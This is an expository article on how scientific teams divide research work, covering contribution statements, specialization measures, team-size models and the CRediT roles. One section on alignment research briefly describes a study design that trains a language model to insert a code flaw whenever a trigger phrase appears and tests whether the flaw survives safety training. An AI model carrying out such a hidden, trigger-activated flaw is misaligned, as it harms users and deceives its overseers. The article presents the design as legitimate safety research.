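# Division of labor and role specialization in scientific teams

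## What a research team divides among its members

Division of labor in a scientific team is how the team distributes activities such as choosing the question, running the experiments, analyzing the data, and writing the paper. Writing on division of labor goes back to Adam Smith and for most of its history dealt with making physical goods. Research teams were harder to study because papers listed their authors but not what each had done. In the late 1990s, some biomedical journals began printing descriptions of each author's contributions, and most of the large-scale evidence on division of labor in science rests on these descriptions. That evidence therefore comes disproportionately from medicine and biology and may not apply as well to other fields.

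Teams now produce most research. The US National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) describes collaborative, interdependent research by more than one person as "becoming the norm". In biomedicine it has been the norm for decades. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Number of Authors per MEDLINE®/PubMed® Citation*, records from 2020–2023 have an average of 6.38 authors, compared with 1.89 for records from before 1975. In astronomy, most papers had a single author up to 1960, but the average had reached about ten by 2025, according to *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026). In *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) analyzed 17 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024 and found a mean of 5.7 authors in medicine, 3.5 in computer science, 2.5 in mathematics and 1.5 in philosophy.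 Author numbers rose throughout that period, so current papers have more authors than these averages.

### One study, from question to paper

Consider a hypothetical but typical biomedical study with six authors. The head of a laboratory has noticed that a drug no longer shrinks some breast tumors it used to shrink, and she suspects a particular protein. She and a postdoctoral researcher (someone who has a doctorate but does not yet run a laboratory) turn this suspicion into a testable question: if they remove the gene for that protein from resistant cells, does the drug work again? They decide which cells to compare, how many repeats to run and which outcome would count against the idea. A pathologist at a nearby hospital sends stored tumor samples. A doctoral student and a technician grow the cells, dose them and count the survivors, while the postdoc removes the gene, which is delicate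 work.

Once the data are collected, a statistician fits a model and the student makes the plots. The effect is strong in one batch of cells and weak in another, and the model doesn't show whether the difference is a discovery or the result of a contaminated dish. The lab head and the postdoc go through the plots with the student, who repeats two of the experiments. The postdoc drafts the paper, the statistician writes the passage on methods, and the lab head rewrites the introduction. The journal's reviewers ask for one more control, the technician runs it, and the journal publishes the paper.

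An activity, in the sense that matters here, is a kind of research work of this sort. The journal *PLOS ONE* long asked authors to sort their work into five: conceiving and designing the study, performing the experiments, contributing materials, analyzing the data, and writing the paper. Haeussler and Sauermann (2016), in *The Division of Labor in Teams*, took the answers from 12,995 papers with 83,727 listed authors and treated each team as a grid, with a row for every member and a column for every activity. A cell holds 1 if the member took part in the activity and 0 if not. For the invented team the grid looks like this:

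| Member | Conceived | Performed | Materials | Analyzed | Wrote | Share of activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab head | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Postdoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Doctoral student | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Technician | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Statistician | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Pathologist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Share of members | 33% | 50% | 17% | 67% | 50% | 43% |

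Write $a_{ij}$ for the cell of member $i$ and activity $j$, with $N$ members and $K$ activities. Reading along a row gives the share of all activities that one person performs,

$$G_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} a_{ij},$$

and reading down a column gives the share of the team that takes part in one activity,

$$D_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ij}.$$

Members with a low $G_i$ are specialists, and those with a high $G_i$ are generalists. An activity with a low $D_j$ is concentrated among a few people. The team averages of the two measures are equal, because each is the number of ones divided by the number of cells (here 13 out of 30, or 43%). So a team cannot make its members more specialized on average without also concentrating its activities. A lower average means a greater division of labor. The mean for the real teams was 56%, so the invented team divides its labor somewhat more than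 most.

Haeussler and Sauermann count anyone at or below 20% as a specialist and anyone above 60% as a generalist. The technician and the pathologist are therefore specialists, and the postdoc is the only generalist. These cut-offs are a convention, and the lab head, at exactly 60%, just misses being a generalist. Comparing pairs of columns also shows which tasks the same people did. In this team, everyone who wrote also analyzed data, whereas the person who supplied materials did nothing else.

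A research team's activities fall into two broad kinds. Conceptual work includes choosing the question, designing the study and interpreting the results. Empirical work includes performing experiments, collecting or preparing data, coding and analysis. Writing draws on both and usually gets its own category. Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues found a similar division in the records of 87,002 papers from the PLOS family of journals, which they examined in *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production*. An author with only one task had most likely performed experiments or, less often, contributed materials, and was unlikely to have designed the study or written the paper. They call the first group of tasks "technical" and the second "conceptual".

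Data analysis involves both empirical and conceptual work, which makes it hard to tell how much of it a team can delegate. In the invented study, fitting the model was empirical work and deciding whether the odd batch was a mistake or a finding was conceptual, but the journal's form has one box for both.

The grid also leaves out time, so a technician's months at the bench count the same as a statistician's week, and it has no column for an afternoon that three people spent discussing the plots. The National Academies distinguish taskwork, such as experimental design, data collection and statistical analysis, from teamwork, which includes explaining complex ideas to one another, managing coordination and using what teammates know. Forms like this record almost only taskwork. *PLOS ONE* did offer a free-text box for other contributions, and authors used it on 18% of papers, for instance to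 credit someone who had recruited subjects or found funding.

### Dividing activities and dividing knowledge

A team also divides knowledge, with one member as the chemist and another as the statistician. Although the statistician usually does the statistics, Haeussler and Sauermann distinguish the division of knowledge from the division of activities, because a single activity may require several kinds of knowledge and a member may know how to do something but not be the one who does it. The pathologist in the invented study, for example, only sent the tumor samples, though she could probably have interpreted them better than anyone else on the paper.

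Even a team of two can divide knowledge and activities independently. *Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* (2020), a press summary of the published version of Haeussler and Sauermann's study, contrasts teams that combine an engineer and a biologist with teams of bio-engineers, who each have both backgrounds. Suppose an engineer and a biologist build a sensor that detects bacteria in blood. They design it, analyze the readings and write the paper together, and they run every test together, with the engineer watching the circuit and the biologist watching the culture. Their knowledge hardly overlaps, yet each performs all of the activities. Two bio-engineers with identical training could instead split the same project, with one designing the sensor and writing the paper while the other runs the tests and analyzes the readings. Each would then perform half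 of the activities, even though they have the same knowledge.

A team's mix of disciplines does not reveal how it splits the work, and the evidence on how the two are related is unsettled. In their 2016 working paper, Haeussler and Sauermann counted how many fields each article belonged to and found less division of labor in interdisciplinary projects. They took this to mean that people from different fields integrate their perspectives by working on the same activities. According to the press summary, the published version found the opposite, that members of interdisciplinary teams specialize in fewer activities. In both accounts, the mix of disciplines and the division of labor remain distinct. According to the summary, it also makes a large difference whether a team mixes field specialists or consists of people who are each interdisciplinary.

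### What an author list leaves out

Until recently, the author list was the only public record of how a team divided its work. It shows who claims credit for the work and who answers for it. The order of names sometimes hints at who did what, but only to readers who know the field's conventions. In biology, as Larivière and colleagues explain, the first author is usually the person who did most of the experiments and the last is the head of the laboratory, with technicians and students in between. In high energy physics, everyone who took part in an experiment is listed, generally in alphabetical order. On the invented paper, the postdoc would come first and the lab head last, and nobody outside the team could tell the technician from the statistician.

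Some author lists are also inaccurate. A guest author (also called an "honorary" or "gift" author) is listed without having contributed much, while a ghost author contributed substantially but is not listed. Larivière and colleagues cite earlier analyses of the biomedical literature that found evidence of honorary authors on 18–19% of sampled articles and of ghost authors on 8–11%. Gift authorship may account for part of the growth in team size. Cunningham and colleagues split the credit for each paper equally among its authors and found that output per author fell as author lists grew. They suspect gift authorship, though they allow that larger collaborations may take more effort. The average of 6.38 names per paper probably differs slightly from the average number of people who did the work.

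A contribution statement is a published note on what each author did. It can distinguish a technician who "performed the experiments" from a statistician who "analyzed the data" and "wrote the paper." Because many journals use fixed categories, outsiders can also compare teams. Many statements now follow CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) cites a count in which about 850,000 papers, or 22.5% of all 2024 publications with full text in one large database, included CRediT roles.

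Contribution statements have limits. Authors report their own contributions, and a powerful team member may negotiate credit that she did not earn. An entry in the *PLOS ONE* form shows only that someone met a minimum threshold, not how much more that person contributed. *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) also argues that predetermined roles may not fit new forms of collaboration.

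The larger difficulty for anyone interested in a field outside medicine is limited coverage. Of the papers that Larivière and colleagues studied, 44.3% were in biomedical research and 43.5% in clinical medicine. More recent samples are broader but still lean toward medicine. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026), which covers 2018 to 2025, 43.1% of the papers are from the health sciences. Contribution statements remain uncommon in visualization and human–computer interaction, two branches of computing.

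### Alignment research and the question of delegation

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. It includes experiments on trained models and mathematical or conceptual work on how an idealized system would behave. In an empirical project, researchers might train a language model to normally write sound code but insert a flaw whenever the request contains a certain phrase, put the model through ordinary safety training, and then measure how often the flaw still appears. In a theoretical project, they might try to prove whether, and under which assumptions, an agent that maximizes a fixed goal would have reason to let its operators switch it off.

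Delegation is urgent in this field because more people want to enter it than its experienced researchers can direct. A research lead chooses a project's direction and judges its results. A junior researcher can execute research but has not yet led an independent project. One lead can give many juniors useful work if the lead can divide the project into tasks and write down the goal, method and test of success for each before handing it over. If the project can't be divided this way, every additional junior takes up more of the lead's time, which is the scarcest on the team.

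Of the two example projects, the empirical one has parts that resemble the bench work in the cancer study. Someone has to assemble the coding problems, run the training and score the output, and a lead could write instructions for much of that. The other project, the proof, has no obvious counterpart to counting cells. Even in the empirical project, somebody has to notice if the flaw vanished for an uninteresting reason, such as safety training making the model worse at writing code of any kind. It is far from clear whether a junior working from instructions could do this.

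Biomedical contribution records show which activities teams split, but not how much direction the person at the bench needed. A technician who worked for a month from a written protocol and one who consulted the postdoc six times a day are both recorded as having "performed the experiments". Before taking on another junior, a lead in alignment research would mostly want to know which parts of a project someone who didn't conceive it can carry out, and how much direction they would need.

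## Why specialization pays and what limits it

With enough training, all six people in the invented cancer study could have done every activity, but the study would have taken far longer. The postdoc had removed genes from cells many times, so she worked faster than a beginner and spoiled fewer dishes. Economists call this learning by doing, and it is a reason to have each person repeat a few activities. Haeussler and Sauermann add that learning may get easier as someone's knowledge of an activity grows, which would make repetition even more useful.

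Specialization also saves time and money when work requires expensive equipment or long training, because the team can equip and train only a few people, who then use the equipment or skills often. The statistician spent years learning her methods, and it would be wasteful for the doctoral student to do the same just to fit one model.

People also differ in what they do best. Suppose the lab head needs two days to fit a model and two days to design an experiment, while the student needs three days for the model and twelve for the design. The lab head is faster at both, but the student should still fit the model, because that is where the student has a comparative advantage. The student takes only one day longer to fit it, and the lab head gets two free days to design the experiment, which would take the student twelve.

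Splitting the work also takes time. The technician has to tell the student which dish got which dose, and the statistician has to wait for the counts. If a spreadsheet column is labeled "survival", the statistician may read it as a percentage when the student meant a number of cells. Someone then has to combine the pieces into a single argument. The time and errors that come from splitting the work are called the coordination cost.

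### The best size for a team

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits the division of labor. A small town, for example, cannot keep a liver specialist busy. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy 1994, first published in 1992) argues that coordination costs usually matter more. A large city has many pediatricians with much the same skills, so a shortage of patients can't be what keeps them from specializing further. But parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several doctors if each treated only one disease. Pediatricians do specialize in liver disease and cancer, which take extensive knowledge to detect and treat.

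Becker and Murphy also ask why the pin factories in Smith's England didn't merge and divide the work more finely. They answer that merging would have cost more than it gained. They concede that such examples could have other explanations, for instance that each factory made pins of a different quality.

Their model turns the trade-off into a formula for the best team size. A product requires very many tasks, and the least-finished task caps the output. A team of $n$ identical workers splits the tasks evenly, so each worker takes a share $1/n$ and can spend $n$ times as long on each task as someone who does them all. She uses part of that time to learn the task and the rest to do it. If hourly productivity rises with learning time to the power $\theta$, she produces the most by spending a share $\theta/(1+\theta)$ of her time learning. Output on each task then grows in proportion to $n^{1+\theta}$,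 so output per person grows in proportion to $n^{\theta}$.

Becker and Murphy then subtract a coordination cost, which for them includes shirking and bargaining over shares as well as poor communication. Net output per member is

$$y = A H^{\gamma} n^{\theta} - \lambda n^{\beta}.$$

Here $H$ is the workers' general knowledge, $\gamma$ measures how much that knowledge helps, and $A$ is the level of technology. The coordination cost per member is $\lambda n^{\beta}$, where $\lambda$ sets its level and $\beta$ sets how fast it rises with team size $n$. If every member has to talk to every other member, each has $n-1$ conversations, so $\beta$ is about 1.

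A larger team pays as long as one more member adds more to the first term than to the second. At the best size the two additions are equal:

$$\theta A H^{\gamma} n^{\theta-1} = \beta\lambda n^{\beta-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n^{*} = \left(\frac{\theta A H^{\gamma}}{\beta\lambda}\right)^{1/(\beta-\theta)}.$$

This is a maximum only if $\beta$ is larger than $\theta$, that is, if coordination costs eventually rise faster than the gains. Otherwise the team should grow until it includes everyone available.

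With the illustrative values $AH^{\gamma}=10$, $\theta=0.5$, $\lambda=1.25$ and $\beta=1$, the fraction in brackets is $5/1.25=4$, the exponent is 2, and the best team has 16 members.

| Team size | Output before coordination | Coordination cost | Net output | Net output if λ doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.25 | 8.75 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 15 | **10** |
| 16 | 40 | 20 | **20** | 0 |
| 36 | 60 | 45 | 15 | −30 |
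| 64 | 80 | 80 | 0 | −80 |

Doubling $\lambda$ to 2.5 cuts the best size to 4 and net output per member to 10. A team that stayed at 16 would lose all its output to coordination. Becker and Murphy didn't estimate these values for any real team. The closer $\beta$ is to $\theta$, the more sharply the best size responds to a change in $\lambda$.

At the best size, coordination takes up a share $\theta/\beta$ of what the team produces, which is half in this example. So a team that spends much of its week in meetings isn't necessarily too large, because the division of labor may add more output than coordination takes up.

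Specialization in this model is also far more complete than in real teams. Each task belongs to only one person, so each member of a team of six would do 17% of the tasks, compared with 56% of activities in Haeussler and Sauermann's real teams, which averaged about six members. Part of the gap comes from the broad categories in the journal's form, since three people who "analyzed the data" may have analyzed different parts of it. The rest suggests that some activities are harder to separate than others, which Becker and Murphy rule out by assuming that all tasks depend on one another equally.

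### The burden of knowledge

In the formula, more knowledge makes a larger team worthwhile. If $AH^{\gamma}$ doubles to 20 while the other numbers stay the same, the best team grows from 16 to 64. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, also expects specialization to rise with knowledge, but because researchers take longer to reach the frontier of a field when there is more to learn. A researcher can study longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower part of the field and rely on colleagues for the rest.

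The microprocessor is his example. Ted Hoff had the original idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he may have been the only person in the world who could.

Jones pictures the knowledge behind a technology as a circle with depth $D$. An inventor who covers a fraction $b$ of the circle must learn an amount $bD$, and a team needs $1/b$ people, rounded up, to cover the whole circle. Suppose the depth is 100 and each inventor learns 50. Each covers half the circle, so the team needs two people. If the depth doubles and inventors learn 75 each, they know more than their predecessors but cover only 37.5% of the circle, so the team needs three. Expertise narrows whenever depth grows faster than the amount people choose to learn.

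To test this, Jones used about 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it trended upward in all 36 technology categories. Inventors' age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Jones measured specialization by how likely solo inventors were to switch fields between consecutive patents, and that probability fell by about 6% per decade.

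He then compared fields, estimating the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their solo inventors were less likely to switch fields. But the age at first invention hardly varied, at about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. Jones's explanation is that people choosing a career avoid crowded fields and fields that take long to learn, until the expected rewards even out. Nobody then has reason to study longer in a deep field than in a shallow one, so inventors in deep fields learn a narrower part of them.

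Jones's argument is strongest when the trends are taken together. If the frontier of knowledge were not advancing, longer training should produce broader people, but Jones found that training grew longer while expertise grew narrower. He acknowledges that each trend alone has other possible explanations. The age data cover only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up and are not a random sample. Solo inventors may also have become an unusual group as teamwork spread.

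The evidence concerns patents rather than papers, and it bears more on how people divide knowledge than on how they divide activities. Jones's theory predicts that a modern project will need a chemist and a statistician where one person might once have been both, but not which of them will run the experiments. The trend could also reverse if a scientific revolution simplified a field or better teaching brought students to the frontier sooner.

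### How activities depend on one another

Whether two activities can be assigned to different people depends largely on how often work has to pass between the two. Haeussler and Sauermann, drawing on organization theory from the 1960s and 1970s, distinguish four cases.

Under *pooled* interdependence, people work separately and the team combines their results at the end. In the cancer study, the student could count surviving cells at low doses while the technician counts them at high doses. They need to agree on a counting rule before they start, but then needn't talk until both have finished.

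In *sequential* interdependence, one person's output is another's input. The pathologist selects and labels tumor samples, and the student measures the protein in them. If the samples come late, the student has to wait. The two coordinate at the handoff, when the student has to learn what the labels mean and how the hospital stored the tissue.

Interdependence is *reciprocal* when work goes back and forth between people. The postdoc tries to remove the gene, the technician tests the cells and finds some of the protein still there, and the postdoc adjusts the procedure and tries again. Neither can finish alone, and each round adds another chance of delay or misunderstanding. Conceiving a study and writing it up often involve such exchanges, which may be one reason the number of people doing these tasks grows much more slowly than the team.

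Activities with *simultaneous* interdependence have to happen at the same time. For example, an engineer and a biologist testing a blood sensor can't work separately and exchange notes if the engineer has to adjust the circuit while the biologist reacts to changes in the culture.

The kind of interdependence between two activities can change. In the cancer study, experiment and analysis began as a sequence, with the student handing counts to the statistician. They became an exchange when the student had to go back to the bench because of the weak batch.

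The content of a handoff matters as well as its frequency. Some intermediate results, such as a table of cell counts with its units, are easy to write down and can be passed on in minutes. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down. For example, an experienced technician may see from the look of a dish that the cells are about to die but be unable to state a rule for it. Teaching that skill to someone else may take weeks of working side by side. Haeussler and Sauermann therefore expect coordination costs to differ even between two projects with the same flow of work. If most of what the next person needs is tacit, it is often more efficient for the same person to do both activities. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* argues that language models make connected activities easier to give to different people, which in Becker and Murphy's terms would lower $\lambda$.

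### Where to cut a project

The same reasoning applies inside an activity. Decomposability is how far a team can divide an activity into parts that different people can do with little contact. The idea owes much to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) defines a system as nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups with strong links inside each group and very weak links between groups. Over a short period, each group then behaves almost as if the others weren't there. Simon proposed in *The architecture of complexity* (1962) that complex systems in general are nearly decomposable.

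Herbert Simon illustrated the advantage of building from stable sub-assemblies with a story about two watchmakers, which Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* retells. The watchmaker who builds sub-assemblies finishes far sooner than the one who works with loose parts and has to start over after every interruption. A research team gets a similar benefit from a well-documented dataset or a labeled stock of frozen cells, which remains usable after the person who made it has left.

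For projects that create something new, von Hippel (1990), in *Task Partitioning*, defines the interdependence of two tasks as the probability that work on one will require related problem-solving in the other. He compares two ways to split the design of an airplane between two firms, either into body and engine or into front half and back half. The total work is the same, but the second split would keep the firms in constant negotiation because the shape of the front can't be settled without the shape of the back.

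His definition can be applied to four tasks from the cancer study. The probabilities here are invented.

| | Remove gene | Dose and count cells | Fit model | Interpret plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove gene** | – | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| **Dose and count cells** | 0.6 | – | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Fit model** | 0.05 | 0.1 | – | 0.7 |
| **Interpret plots** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | – |

Suppose two people share these tasks. The expected number of task pairs that will need joint problem-solving is the sum of the probabilities for the pairs split between them. If one person does both bench tasks and the other fits the model and interprets the plots, that sum is 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.45. If one person instead removes the gene and fits the model while the other counts cells and interprets the plots, the sum is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.5, more than three times as high, although each person still has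 two tasks.

Dividing a project well also changes the team size that Becker and Murphy's model implies. Sixteen people who all have to talk to one another form 120 pairs. If the project splits into four nearly separate parts, with four people on each, and one person from each group talks to their counterparts in the others, only 30 pairs need to talk. How much coordination a team needs therefore depends on the project as well as the people, and a project that splits into nearly separate parts can support a larger team.

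Paul Cilliers, a philosopher who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, thought Simon's hope for near-decomposability a little optimistic, because even a few links between groups can have large effects that are hard to predict. Adding up probabilities, as in the example, misses this because it treats every crossing as equally important. A link of 0.2 between counting cells and interpreting plots looks minor, but a crossing about a contaminated dish can overturn the paper's conclusion.

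A team that can't divide its work cleanly can make it easier for specialists to share information. Von Hippel cites a comparison of car makers in which Japanese designers of body parts sent preliminary shapes to the designers of the stamping dies more often than American and European designers did. The die designers could then start earlier and ask for changes while these were still cheap. A lab can do the same by showing the statistician the first ten measurements instead of waiting for all thousand. Such cases make his argument plausible, but he offered them as anecdotes and called for experiments to measure the effect of dividing work in different ways.

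### When the tasks aren't known in advance

Becker and Murphy assume a fixed set of tasks that are known from the start, all necessary and equally difficult. This simplification is reasonable for making pins. In research, a result can make a planned task pointless or create one that nobody foresaw, and the project may no longer need a narrow skill that someone spent months learning. The gain from specialization then shrinks, while the coordination cost rises because people have to agree on a new plan. If surprises in the illustrative example lower $AH^{\gamma}$ from 10 to 8 and raise $\lambda$ by a quarter, the best team size falls from 16 to between 6 and 7, and net output per member drops by almost half.

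Jones makes a similar assumption about knowledge. In his model, inventors choose a specialty for life, and a team knows which circle of knowledge it has to cover. But an actual research team may discover halfway through a project that it needs an expert it never thought of including. Its members might not recognize the problem as one that such an expert could solve.

How much this matters depends on how novel the project is. According to von Hippel, most innovation projects are fairly routine, and experienced people can predict where trouble will arise. An engineer knows that a new piston shape will affect the cylinder head and probably won't affect the alternator. Routine can remove interdependence altogether. Two decorators who each design half a room must normally keep adapting to each other. But if they work for a hotel chain with a strict formula, one can do the windows and the other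 the furniture. A research lead needs something like that formula to hand over a specified task, and a novel project may not have one yet.

For very novel projects, von Hippel recommends dividing the work as it unfolds. A team that wants to build an exceptionally fast computer might first compare a single very fast processor with many processors running in parallel. The two designs create different subproblems, so it makes little sense to assign detailed tasks before choosing between them. He considers this approach low-risk because a poor division in one part of the project won't necessarily undermine good divisions elsewhere. That holds only if the project is nearly decomposable, which is hard to know early on.

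Redividing the tasks late in a project can make finished work useless, and people who want to save it may settle for a worse solution. In the cancer study, a team with months of cell counts would be tempted to explain away the odd batch rather than start again with fresh cells.

Von Hippel suspects that the people doing the work are often best placed to decide on new boundaries between tasks, because they see new information first. The student at the bench would be the first to notice that one batch behaved differently. But the student would need to understand why the lab head and the postdoc had chosen that comparison to see that the plan had to change, and a list of doses and counting rules doesn't explain their reasons.

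## How records of contributions show who did what

In 1997, Rennie and colleagues proposed that papers should describe what each author did instead of only listing names. A few biomedical journals soon adopted the idea, as Li, Zhang and Larivière (2023) recount in *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems*. In September 1997, the British medical journal *BMJ* ran an editorial titled *Authorship is dying: long live contributorship*.

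PLOS, a non-profit publisher, has printed contribution statements since it launched its first journals in 2003. It originally used the five categories used above for the cancer study. Other journals made up their own lists or let authors write what they liked. Of the 15 most cited multidisciplinary journals in 2014, 11 required a statement but only three offered a template, which made papers from different journals hard to compare.

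In 2012, Harvard University and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, led a workshop on a common list of contributor roles. The resulting list, CRediT, appeared in 2015. PLOS had helped develop and test it, according to Morton in *What author order can (and cannot) tell us*, and replaced its own five categories with it in 2016. CRediT became an American national standard in January 2022, according to the National Information Standards Organization (NISO, 2022).

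The table groups the 14 roles by purpose, with definitions shortened from NISO's *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022). The last column gives the old PLOS category that Li and colleagues matched to each role.

| Purpose | CRediT role | What it covers | Old PLOS category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Conceptualization | Forming and revising the research goals | Conceived |
| | Methodology | Designing methods, creating models | None |
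| Producing evidence | Investigation | Performing experiments, collecting data | Performed |
| | Data curation | Annotating, cleaning and maintaining data | Materials |
| | Software | Writing and testing code | Materials |
| | Resources | Supplying samples, patients, instruments or computing | Materials |
| Analyzing and checking | Formal analysis | Applying statistical or other formal techniques | Analyzed |
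| | Validation | Verifying that results can be reproduced | Analyzed |
| | Visualization | Preparing figures and other data displays | Analyzed |
| Writing | Original draft | Writing the first version | Wrote |
| | Review and editing | Commenting on and revising the text | Wrote |
| Organizing | Supervision | Overseeing and mentoring | None |
| | Project administration | Managing and coordinating the work | None |
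| | Funding acquisition | Obtaining the money | Materials |

These roles haven't changed since 2015. Researchers have proposed many additions, but Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues doubt that one list could suit every discipline (*Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*, 2026). They write for the committee that maintains CRediT. The committee lacks the resources for a full revision and has published example tasks for each role instead.

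### What changed when the form changed

Li and colleagues compared 198,465 *PLOS ONE* papers from 2012 to 2020 to find out whether records from before and after 2016 can be combined. About 122,000 of the papers used the old categories and 76,000 used the new ones. Matching the two lists took some judgment. For example, whether data curation counts as contributing materials depends on what a field means by "data". Li and colleagues put funding acquisition under materials in their table, but in their discussion they describe it as having no counterpart.

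After the switch to CRediT, teams credited only slightly smaller shares of their members with conceiving, performing and analyzing, three of the old categories. Li and colleagues suggest that people apply a stricter standard to each role when they have more roles to choose from.

Writing changed more, because teams gave the review and editing role to many more people than they used to list under "wrote the paper", especially people in the middle of the author list. Medical journals commonly require every author to help draft or revise the paper, and Li and colleagues suspect that some teams use this role to satisfy the rule for people who did little else. The old "contributed materials" category had no usable equivalent among the new roles. Data curation went mostly to authors near the front of the list and funding acquisition to those at the end, and teams listed fewer people under resources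 or software than they had under "contributed materials".

Anyone who merges the two sets of records could therefore mistake a change in the reporting form for a change in how teams work. The length of the list also affects who counts as a specialist. The statistician in the cancer study performed two of five activities, or 40%. Under CRediT she would get formal analysis and original draft, since Hosseini and colleagues count drafting a substantial part of one section as original drafting. If the paper used all 14 roles, the same work would give her a share of 14%, making her a specialist by Haeussler and Sauermann's 20% cut-off.

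### Measuring a team from its statement

Haeussler and Sauermann explain their measures using two hypothetical teams, each with five members and four activities. $G_i$ is the share of activities that member $i$ performs, and $D_j$ is the share of members who perform activity $j$.

| Member | Team A performs | $G_i$ | Team B performs | $G_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 1, 2, 4 | 75% |
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 1, 2, 4 | 75% |
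| 3 | 4 | 25% | 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 1, 2, 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 2, 3 | 50% | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% |
| **Average** | | **30%** | | **70%** |

In team A, the shares of members who perform activities 1 to 4 are 20%, 40%, 20% and 40%, which again average 30%. In team B they are 80%, 80%, 40% and 80%, which average 70%. As in the cancer study, the two averages for each team agree because both equal the number of ones divided by the number of cells, 6 out of 20 for team A and 14 out of 20 for team B. The second average therefore adds no information about a team, and anything further has to come from the separate rows and columns. For instance, team B's average of 70% does not show that one member is a specialist who does only activity 3.

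Within a single team, the average share of activities per author equals the average share of the team per activity, but the two averages can differ when many teams are combined. In Haeussler and Sauermann's data, the average author performs 51% of the activities on a paper, while the average activity involves 56% of the team. The 51% figure counts every author once, so it gives more weight to large teams, whose members are more specialized.

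Correlations show which activities the same members tend to perform. A correlation of 1 means that exactly the same members perform both activities, and a negative correlation means that different members tend to perform each. In team B, activities 1, 2 and 4 have a correlation of 1 with one another and −0.61 with activity 3. In team A, activities 2 and 4 have no member in common, and their correlation is −0.67.

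In a group of only five, one person can change these numbers a lot, so Haeussler and Sauermann estimated the links between activities from all their *PLOS ONE* papers, comparing coauthors within each paper. They also accounted for seniority and publication record, because senior people may keep the activities they enjoy. Authors who wrote were also likely to have conceived the study and analyzed data, and those who performed experiments were likely to have analyzed data too. Those who supplied materials were less likely to have done each of the other standard activities.

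None of these measures compares two people directly. The Jaccard overlap does, by dividing the number of activities that both perform by the number that at least one of them performs. If $S_i$ is the set of activities that member $i$ performs,

$$J(i,k) = \frac{|S_i \cap S_k|}{|S_i \cup S_k|}.$$

In the cancer study, the lab head and the postdoc both conceived, analyzed and wrote, and the postdoc also performed experiments, so their overlap is 3/4. The doctoral student and the statistician did three activities between them and shared only analysis, so their overlap is 1/3. The pathologist has an overlap of 0 with everyone else.

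Jaccard overlap ignores roles that neither person performs, which is useful with a list as long as CRediT's 14 roles. If two specialists each perform a single, different role, their overlap is 0. A measure that counted the 12 roles neither performs as agreement would give 86%.

Overlap can also distinguish teams with the same $G$ and $D$. Suppose a team has four members and four activities, and each member does two. In one such team, two members do activities 1 and 2 and the other two do 3 and 4. In another, the members do 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. Every $G_i$ and every $D_j$ is 50% in both teams. But in the first team, overlap is 1 between two members who do the same activities and 0 otherwise, while in the second, each person shares one activity with each of two colleagues, for an overlap of 1/3. If a member leaves the first team, one colleague knows both of that person's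 activities, whereas in the second team two colleagues each know one.

### How far to trust a statement

All these measures rely on the contribution statement being accurate. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* reports a survey in which 21 researchers described who had done what on a recent paper, first in their own words and then with CRediT. During piloting, the list of roles reminded some people of work they had forgotten, and they changed their first answers. A team that fills in a form at the end of a long project may also forget some of the work its members did.

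Some errors are deliberate. Students may feel pressure to list a supervisor under more roles, and colleagues may find it awkward to show how little a coauthor did. One survey participant pointed out that advisors have the final say. Most participants were recruited through one researcher's recent collaborators and their contacts, so the survey is better evidence that these pressures exist than of how common they are.

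Haeussler and Sauermann argue that contribution statements should be reasonably accurate because people who claim a role also take responsibility for mistakes in it, and coauthors have an interest in not giving away credit. This should make statements more reliable than a survey in which people rate only their own work. Haeussler and Sauermann also note that *PLOS ONE* had published roughly 98,000 articles by April 2014 but only 147 corrections to contributions or author order. That is weaker support than it looks, because corrections would also be rare if nobody checked the statements or if a student who disagreed kept quiet. Obvious errors do get through, and the two researchers had to drop 61 papers whose statements credited nobody with writing.

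The design of a form also affects the answers. *Author contributions to ecological publications* cites a comparison at the *Croatian Medical Journal*, which classed people as honorary authors if their reported contributions didn't meet medical authorship rules. This group included 63% of authors when the form offered categories of contribution, but only 19% when a checklist made the required contributions clear. Authors who used the checklist probably hadn't contributed more, but it may have prompted them to give the answers that editors wanted.

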